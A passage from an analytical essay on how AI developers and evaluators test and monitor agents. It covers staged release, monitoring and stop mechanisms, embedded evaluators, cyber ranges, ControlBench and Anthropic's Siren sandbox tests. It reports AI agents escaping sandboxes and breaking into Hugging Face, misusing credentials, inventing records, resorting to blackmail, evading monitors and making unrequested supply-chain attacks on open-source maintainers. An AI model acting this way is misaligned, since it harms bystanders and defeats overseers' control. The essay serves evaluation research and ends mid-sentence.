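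OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but calculating a control failure rate would also require the number of opportunities the model had to circumvent them. The episode is good evidence for staged release, because faults that the tests had missed appeared in real use while few people had access. It also shows a second use for simulation, which is replaying a known failure to check a repair quickly.

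### Monitoring and the power to stop

How much a developer learns from real use depends on its monitors. OpenAI replayed the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one. The escape through DNS in September is better evidence, because the monitors flagged it live, within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

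An alert is useful only if somebody can then stop the system. OpenAI has built a service called Control Room for its research work. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing output, so when someone orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests. With this design, interruptibility, which replayed conversations barely test, no longer depends on whether the model obeys. But Control Room doesn't cover customers' use, and cutting off a model's output doesn't necessarily end a program that the model has already started on another machine.

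Monitors can also miss actions. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, reports that Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One could have let agents hide many of their actions from the system. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor, so it wants the criteria for crossing a first industry-wide capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

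### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check most branches of a safety case from published test results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

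In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

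OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo is placing a team of six there for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
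- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Simulated tests are most relevant to the claim about evaluations. The claims depend on each other, because a clean record in internal use means little if the monitors couldn't have detected an attempt. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

The companies still choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Compulsory testing would reduce the companies' discretion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises an earlier essay in which Amodei asked for qualified third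 parties to test models and for a government agency that could block them.

European Union law already requires some of this evidence. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 offers one way to comply. Under the code, simulations are one of several accepted evaluation methods, and results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test environment. Providers should also test whether their safeguards work and monitor models after release. The suggested safeguards include staged access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the code, applies to models released to outsiders and, in some cases, to internal models that might get round oversight.

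Under the code, providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* urges companies to publish such criteria before deciding whether a model meets them, and says there is almost no literature on what the standards should be. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to approve, and may approve a dangerous model for release. The objection is strongest for a model that might hide its intentions, because the part of the safety case about how often it tries to leave its scope would rest on tests it could recognise as tests. It is weaker for a routine agent with narrow permissions, whose safeguards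 engineers can inspect.

### Harm that comes before the evidence

Evidence from use arrives only after people have been exposed to the system. To see how much this matters, suppose that a monitor notices each failure with probability q, that failures occur at a rate of λ a day, and that the developer needs τ days to halt the system after noticing one. Then

expected failures before the halt = 1/q + λ × τ

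The first term is the average number of failures up to and including the first one the monitor detects. The second is the number that occur while the developer is halting the system. A system that handles ten million tasks a day at full release and fails in one of every 100,000 would fail 100 times a day, but only once a day at 1% of that scale. If the monitor detects half the failures and the developer takes a day to halt the system, the developer should expect 102 failures at full release and 3 at 1% of that scale.

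Staging reduces only the second term, and the first is never less than one. Staged release is therefore a good answer to the objection when each failure is small, reversible and easy to notice, as when an agent reads the wrong file or damages code that has a good backup. It does not answer the objection when a single failure would be intolerable, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack that disables a power grid. OpenAI recognised such cases in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where one criterion for tracking a capability is that its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

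Slow harms are also a problem. If a planted flaw in some software does nothing for a year, q is close to zero for that year, and the developer may widen access several times before anyone finds it. Other failures may occur only after a wide release, for example if they depend on criminals getting access. A halt also doesn't undo what has already spread. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt in that case, but a developer also couldn't recall a recipe for a weapon or a stolen copy of a model.

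For harms like these, the developer needs convincing evidence from the system's design, an inability argument or hard tests before anyone uses the system. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to search for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too serious to risk there. The auditors alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds, and adjust their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The same searches let OpenAI check whether its safeguards would catch such behaviour, so developers still depend on simulated environments for evidence about harms that staged release can't provide.

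## Whether replica environments measure how much harm a capability does

The same break-in can ruin one company and barely trouble another that has good backups and alert staff. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, which tricks people into opening a malicious link or file. A phishing email may only tell somebody that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless, and the model that writes it isn't given the attachment. The only way to ensure that a model refuses to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. How much harm the email does depends largely on the recipient's defences, such as scanners and lists of known malicious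 sites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the text. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that information about pathogens is readily available online and that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the practical work.

They therefore want testers to assess marginal risk, which is another term for effect size. They and a large group of colleagues had judged that openly released models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk by generating intimate images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws is probably out of date, since cyber defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find them.

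Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This modest reply is stronger when applied to agents. In the phishing example, a person keeps the malicious part of the plan from the model. An agent that carries out a whole attack sees most of the plan, so it is better placed to refuse. An agent's capability also matters in every setting. If it can't break into an undefended network despite good elicitation, it is unlikely to break into a similar defended one. A replica network can therefore provide a rough upper limit on the agent's chance of success in harder settings, even if it can't establish how much harm would follow.

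Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. They recommend adversarial tests for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and one capability they wanted to know about early was automating a complex cyberattack from start to finish. They also want outsiders to lead such tests, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack system it can may discover a danger it cannot fix.

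### The Last Ones

AISI's first attempt to measure complete attacks used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a replica network built for practising or testing attacks). The agent starts with access to an invented company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which the range's designers grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

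The range tests whether a model can use many skills in succession across several machines, as a real attack requires. AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles each test particular skills in isolation. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved 73% of these puzzles. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the range.

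With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had not completed it at all.

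A replica can also mislead testers about a particular kind of harm. The older version of the model failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The number of completed steps gives more information than a count of successes, but it doesn't measure harm. An agent that completes 16 of the 32 steps hasn't necessarily done half the damage of one that completes them all. It may have taken nothing of value, or it may already hold passwords that would let a human accomplice do the rest. To measure harm, testers would have to estimate how much each step harms the victim, which is hard to do when the victim is an invented company with no real customers.

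Small changes in the reliability of each step also have a large effect on the chance of completing a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an agent gets one try at each. To finish 30% of the time, it must succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it needs about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the success rate. A small extra obstacle at each step would reduce the rate just as sharply, so the obstacles the replica leaves out matter a good deal.

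### The missing defenders

AISI says its range has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. In July 2026, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

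A simple calculation gives an idea of how much they might matter. Suppose an agent completes all 32 steps in 60% of attempts when nobody is watching. Now suppose defenders have a 5% chance of detecting it at each step, the steps are independent, and detection ends the attack. Then

P(success) = 0.60 × (1 − 0.05)^32 ≈ 0.60 × 0.19 ≈ 0.12

The success rate falls from 60% to about 12%. The answer depends heavily on the invented 5%:

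| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of avoiding detection for 32 steps | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

A company that catches intruders at one step in ten is therefore nearly 30 times as safe from this agent as one that never looks for them, even though the agent and the network's software are the same. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. So the results on The Last Ones could seriously overestimate the danger to a well-guarded company but be fairly accurate for a poorly guarded one.

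The assumptions matter too. Detection ends an attack only if somebody acts on the alert in time. If staff ignore half the alerts, a 5% chance of detection has the effect of a 2.5% one, and the success rate is about 27%. If they respond to every alert but only three of the steps can set one off, it is about 51%. An agent may also attack differently when it knows that somebody is watching. The Last Ones doesn't penalize actions that would set off alerts, so an agent has no reason to avoid them. Testers therefore couldn't find the right detection rate by counting those alerts. An agent that tried to avoid detection would set off fewer, though it might also work more slowly and fail more often.

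Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a little evidence on how well models avoid detection. It gives separate scores for attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading defences. On the short challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% for attacking networks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. The evasion scores were almost identical, at 52% and 51%. Tests in an undefended replica would measure the improvement in attacking but not the lack of improvement in evasion, so they would probably overstate how much more harm Astra could do than Sol to a company that monitors its network. This comparison covers only two models, and both were already close to the maximum on attacking networks.

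### A hardened range

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and software on its machines that automatically blocks some malicious activity. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had no planted path, as Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

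Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research section in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault ended another early), and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so the result is far less uncertain than 3 out of 10. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

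These results weaken one objection to The Last Ones, that models succeed only by following a trail their testers laid. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. But the objection about defenders still stands, because Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to act, but a company that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings might find the intruder already in control.

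Several other features made the range easier than AISI intended or than a well-run network would be. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, as they should have had to. They still had no login details, but AISI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that they started from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. The next version of the range will isolate its parts better and test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

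In other respects a real company may be an easier target. The range was small and tidy, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. It also used no cloud services, which AISI describes as unusual today. Cloud services could make a real network harder or easier to attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

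The Zero Energy result is strong evidence of a capability, and AISI considers it consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the newer models can do something their predecessor couldn't, at least with the same setup. But neither result shows how much harm the models add to what human intruders already do, because AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker or publish a comparison with skilled people attacking the same range.

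### A trial with people in a laboratory

Biology provides a rare example of a test that measures both sides of that comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices, randomly divided into two groups, attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models, and the other could use the internet but not AI.

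Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect on completing the sequence, so the similar rates don't show that AI was no help. By a standard approximation, the counts are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would have been, or nearly tripling it.

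Many people who never finished the sequence succeeded at parts of it, so the researchers learned more by combining results from the separate tasks. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

A modest benefit on each task could become a large one over a sequence. If a project requires three independent tasks and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The ends of the interval give multipliers of about 0.4 and 18, although success rates can rise 18-fold only if they start low. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make complex laboratory work easy for novices, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

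Success in the trial depends on what a novice can do in the laboratory with the model's help, not just on the quality of the model's answers, which is what a written biology test measures. The novice has to ask a useful question, understand the reply, notice when it is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. A model may do very well on a written test and still be little help if its user can't follow its advice or doesn't know which detail matters. Written tests can also fail to account for what the user could do without the model, so they may give credit for an answer the user would have found online in ten minutes.

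Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier OpenAI study on these grounds. The study compared people who used a language model with people who used only the internet. They considered this much better than having no baseline, but the study measured access to information, and making a biological weapon also requires a laboratory, materials and equipment. Hong and colleagues included practical work in their trial. It still doesn't establish whether AI can help somebody obtain a laboratory and supplies, so a person who can complete the tasks may still be unable to cause harm.

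The trial used mid-2025 models, which limits what we can learn from it about late 2026. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Newer models may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. A written test can be repeated on a new model in a day, but recruiting and supervising 153 people takes months, so the more realistic evidence will usually concern older models. It would be sensible to use the trial to study how well written scores predict laboratory success, but a single trial with an uncertain result isn't enough to establish that relationship.

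### When a replica overstates harm and when it understates it

The errors in a replica network don't all point the same way. The most important ones, with the direction in which each is likely to push an estimate of harm, are these:

| Feature of the test | Likely error in the estimate of harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches the network or responds to alerts | Too high for a company with a good security team, about right for one without |
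| The agent starts inside the network | Too high for an attacker who must first get in |
| The developer's safeguards are off | Too high for the public product, about right for a copy without safeguards |
| The agent has a small budget or simple supporting software | Too low |
| No person guides the agent | Too low for attackers who work alongside it |
| The network has no old machines or careless employees | Too low for most ordinary companies |
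| Success means reaching one technical goal | Could be either, depending on what the goal is worth |

In its tests of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI says that this limit and its simple supporting software understate what models can do. AISI keeps the limit because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail. The restricted test is useful for following a trend, but it would be a poor basis for estimating harm. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

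There is no particular reason to expect errors in opposite directions to roughly cancel out, because their sizes depend on the victim. A bank with a night-shift security team and few old machines benefits fully from the defences that the range leaves out, and has few of the weaknesses. A small hospital with outdated equipment and nobody watching the alerts has many of the weaknesses and little of that protection. The same result on Zero Energy could therefore overstate the danger to the bank and understate the danger to the hospital. Estimating harm to a whole country requires knowing how many organisations resemble each, which a survey of real networks could establish much better than another run on the range.

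A success rate per attempt can also give the wrong impression of total harm. For attacks of one kind,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × average loss from a success

A replica mainly helps to estimate an attack's chance of success, but harm also depends on the number of attacks, which an agent can change. A criminal group might have enough skilled people to attack 10 companies a year, 4 of them successfully. If it replaced them with an agent that attacks 100 companies a year but succeeds only 12% of the time, as in the detection example, it would break into 12 companies instead of 4. The harm would triple if the average loss stayed the same, even though the success rate fell from 40% to 12%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost $16,800, which is little compared with the wages of skilled staff. This reasoning has a limit, because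 the 88 failed attacks would leave evidence that defenders could share.

The harm attackers could do without the model also changes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, releasing another adds less harm than its test scores suggest. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach capabilities like Astra's during 2027, because they have recently been four to six months behind the leading models. The effect size of one more model would then be smaller, although the total harm from all of them could be larger. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know how much harm it would add, while a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know the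 total.

Defenders can use the same capabilities to reduce harm. AISI had several leading models search for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, which replicates a real system rather than an invented one. In two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems. *When AI leaves the lab*, which covers tests by British government cyber teams, reports that how people organised the work mattered more than which model they used. It attributes the strongest results to models doing narrow tasks within a structured process, with experts checking anything important. In Zero Energy, by contrast, changing the model turned consistent failure into repeated success. The government teams were mostly scanning code for flaws, which many models do about equally well, so their finding may not apply to a long attack.

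Testers could come closer to measuring an effect size by borrowing the design of the laboratory trial. They would give the replica company simulated orders to process and backups to restore, and let a security team defend it. Some attackers would have the agent and others only existing tools. Instead of counting steps, the testers would compare the hours of business lost and the number of records stolen in each group. This would be expensive, since 30 human attempts at 20 hours each on a range like The Last Ones would take 600 hours of expert time, before counting the defenders. The test wouldn't show how many attacks criminals would launch, but it would measure harm with and without the agent on the same network.

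## Whether tests of obedience and restraint measure control

To learn whether an agent will stay within its limits, testers have to give it a limit, a way to break it and a reason to do so. Estimating the harm the agent could do isn't enough. ControlBench gives agents risky jobs with explicit restrictions. Anthropic's Siren gives them ordinary jobs in a weak sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. In a test of two OpenAI models, AISI counted the models' attacks on targets outside their authorized scope.

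Each of these tests produces a failure rate, but a failure can have several causes. The model may lack restraint when tempted, it may disregard a clear instruction, or the safeguards around it may be weak. Developers need to know the cause to decide whether to retrain the model or improve the safeguards.

### Risky jobs with restrictions attached

Li and colleagues built each of ControlBench's 900 tasks from four parts: an objective for the agent, a control condition, a forbidden behaviour, and a criterion for judging whether the agent did the forbidden thing anyway. The control condition may be a restriction, a limit on permissions, a safety requirement or an order to stop. In an invented example, an agent must write a report on a company's servers, but company policy forbids opening files that contain passwords. The agent fails if it uses those files for the report.

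A language model generated candidate tasks, often using known techniques for disguising harmful requests, and people then selected and revised the final set. There are 150 tasks in each of six categories:

- gathering information about internal systems
- keeping unauthorised access to a system
- extracting hidden instructions
- tampering with software that others rely on
- running unauthorised commands
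- evading monitoring or permission checks

Li and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The agents could read and write files, run commands and use the web. Their workspaces contained fake passwords and keys, so the researchers could see whether an agent tried to collect them.

The team compared an agent protected only by the model's own training with two versions that had added protection. One used SafeSkills, publicly available add-ons meant to help an agent recognise and avoid unsafe operations. The other used AutoSkills, which selects add-ons automatically while the agent works. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent continued towards the forbidden behaviour.

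| Tasks | No added protection | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The rate for extracting hidden instructions stayed between 60% and 63%. The published averages imply that the rate across the other three categories fell from about 49% to about 42% with the SafeSkills add-ons.

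Even the overall reductions are a little uncertain. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least five points about 3% of the time, and one of at least four points about 8% of the time. The protected agents also had less time for each task than the unprotected agent (600 seconds rather than 900) and fewer retries (up to five rather than eight). Li and colleagues attribute the reductions to the add-ons, but some of the improvement may have come from giving the agents less time to misbehave.

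The results are good evidence that add-ons like SafeSkills offer weak protection, but much weaker evidence about safeguards in general. SafeSkills mainly influences how an agent interprets its task. It doesn't block access to the fake passwords, as a strict file permission would. Li and colleagues propose a separate layer that would check every tool call and could halt the agent, but they describe it as a design target and have not tested it.

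It is also hard to say how much of the 63% is disobedience. An agent may fail because a disguised request fooled it, or because it understood the restriction and ignored it. Testers could separate these by running each task both with and without its restriction:

effect of the restriction = failure rate without it − failure rate with it

All three of ControlBench's setups include the restrictions, so the results don't show how much the restrictions changed the agents' behaviour. If the agents failed 95% of the tasks without restrictions, a failure rate of 63% with them would mean that they often obeyed, but if they failed 65% without them, the restrictions would hardly have mattered. The transcripts contain some evidence of disobedience. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and then worked towards the forbidden goal by other steps.

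ControlBench covers more of controllability than most tests do, because its conditions include orders to stop and instructions from a higher authority. But Li and colleagues break down the results by kind of attack, not by kind of order, so there is no separate rate for interruptibility. The agent also seems to receive the order as part of the task description, and an order that arrives forty steps into a job may have quite a different effect. Because every task is risky, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score, even though Li and colleagues' definition requires a controllable system to be useful as well.

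### Ordinary jobs in a weak sandbox

Siren gives models harmless tasks in surroundings that contain a temptation. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) wanted to find out what models do after finding a way out of a sandbox, and why, so they built 26 sandboxes with deliberate flaws. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, lists several types, from light separation within a Linux system to complete virtual machines. Combining the sandboxes with different tasks, bait and wording produced more than 1,700 scenarios.

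The task is routine system administration, which gives the agent a legitimate goal. Some tasks cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. The bait would help with the task, so an agent that takes it is usually trying to do its job. The tempting text adds pressure by telling the agent to search thoroughly, stressing the stakes or making the work urgent.

The text never gives the agent permission to leave the sandbox. According to Infobae, Anthropic used Claude to write and test these passages, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or that authorised leaving. The check for authorisation is essential because an agent that left with permission would have been following instructions.

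Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes earlier experiments in which some models resorted to blackmail after the designers deliberately left them no other way to achieve their goals. The rate of misbehavior in such experiments probably overstates how often a model would misbehave when it had better options. Siren's impossible task is less open to this objection, because an agent that can't finish its job can still stop and tell somebody.

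### Looking outside and misusing what is there

Siren has three measures, each stricter than the one before:

- *Reaching outside* means that the agent looked outside the sandbox, or accessed or tried to access something there.
- *Use* means that the agent used the bait.
- *Misaligned use* means that it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits.

Anthropic tested six of its models without the safeguards of the finished products. The four most recent, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

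Clubic describes a typical case of misaligned use in which the agent read a credential it had found outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this. O'Rahilly and Kaviani take this as a sign that the model put its task ahead of security. The measure therefore counts honest misjudgement along with defiance. Both are failures of control for the sandbox's owner, though clearer instructions are more likely to prevent misjudgement than defiance.

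The measures are most informative together:

P(misaligned use) = P(reached outside) × P(misaligned use | reached outside)

The recent models looked outside fairly often, but only between 2% and 8% of those cases led to serious misuse. The published figures imply that Mythos 5 reached outside in roughly three-quarters of scenarios, because it still did so in nearly a quarter after instructions that cut every model's rate by at least 68%. Once outside, it misused the bait about a third of the time. The recent models do better at both stages, but the larger improvement is in what they do after looking outside.

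Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, and O'Rahilly told *Wired* that this could be a main reason, according to ETV Bharat. But the company says this training doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2, whose use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. This makes the low rates a little less reassuring, because nobody can be sure the next model's training will produce the same restraint without knowing what caused it.

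### Stated rules

Wording changed these rates a great deal. O'Rahilly and Kaviani compared the original scenarios with versions that left out the deadlines and explicit costs, the wording about searching and permissions, or all of the tempting text. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that the wording about searching and permissions may have led models to reach outside.

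That is plausible, and it makes the 21% to 32% harder to interpret. People often ask an assistant to search everywhere. If nobody has said where the search should end, an agent that looks outside its sandbox may be taking the request literally.

Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions. The rules forbid reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. They also require the model to stop and report when it needs access it doesn't have. These additions reduced reaching outside by 68% to 96%, depending on the model.

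In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the model a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. Another tool let the model see whether a different model had already reported the flaw. For the four recent models, the results were:

| Setup | Scenarios in which the model reached outside |
|---|---|
| Tempting text, no stated rules | 21–32% |
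| Both reporting tools added | 1.1–10% |
| Sandbox described and six rules stated | about 2% or less |

Testing only one of these setups would be misleading. The bottom row suggests that the models left their sandboxes mostly because it was unclear what was allowed, but someone who saw only the top row might think that they leave whenever it is convenient. Because Anthropic added the description and the rules together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference between the rows.

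The rate under stated rules is the closest Siren comes to a control failure rate. By this measure the recent models did well and Mythos 5 did badly, reaching outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios despite rules against it. Without stated rules, Siren mostly measures how a model behaves by default. This is also useful to know, because operators don't think of every rule they need.

Another reason for caution about temptation tests is that some of what looks like poor restraint may be a lack of alternatives. The same models left the same sandboxes less often when they had tools for reporting the flaw. A model may therefore behave better in a workplace where agents can easily report problems than its results without the tools would suggest.

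### A filter on the agent's commands

Anthropic also used Siren to test a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's restraint. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misaligned use, this check blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of them.

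Anthropic warns that it tuned the filter on the same scenarios, so the filter may do worse on new ones. Tuning it on, say, 20 of the sandboxes and testing it on the other 6 would be fairer. Even then, the test would cover only part of the product, because the scenarios used only command-line commands and the filter doesn't check some of Claude Code's other tools, such as those that read files.

With the stated rules, the reporting tools and the filter all in place, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 1,700 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.18%, or one in 570. That limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test, and the filter had an advantage because it was tested on familiar scenarios.

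With the protections in place, two of the models also completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. An operator might well accept that loss for an agent with access to customer records but not for one that tidies test files. Siren measures this loss, unlike ControlBench, whose tasks are all risky. Because the protections only make an escape less likely, O'Rahilly and Kaviani regard them as an addition to a properly configured sandbox.

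Anthropic also published the rates without the protections. They show that Mythos 5's low combined rate came almost entirely from the protections, while the recent models' rates were already close to zero without them.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra concerned a much more serious kind of overstepping. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which look for dangerous cyber activity, switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026).

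These were supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the real target relies on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* identifies the victims as open-source maintainers, who look after freely shared software. In a real attack, they would be bystanders to the agent's assignment, and many other users of their software could also be harmed.

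The gap between the models looks large, but how far we can trust it depends on the number of runs. Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though other totals are possible. With 48 runs each, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. We could then be fairly confident that Astra completed such attacks more often than Sol, but not that it did so nearly five times as often.

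Nor does the gap prove that Astra has less restraint. The test counted completed attacks, and

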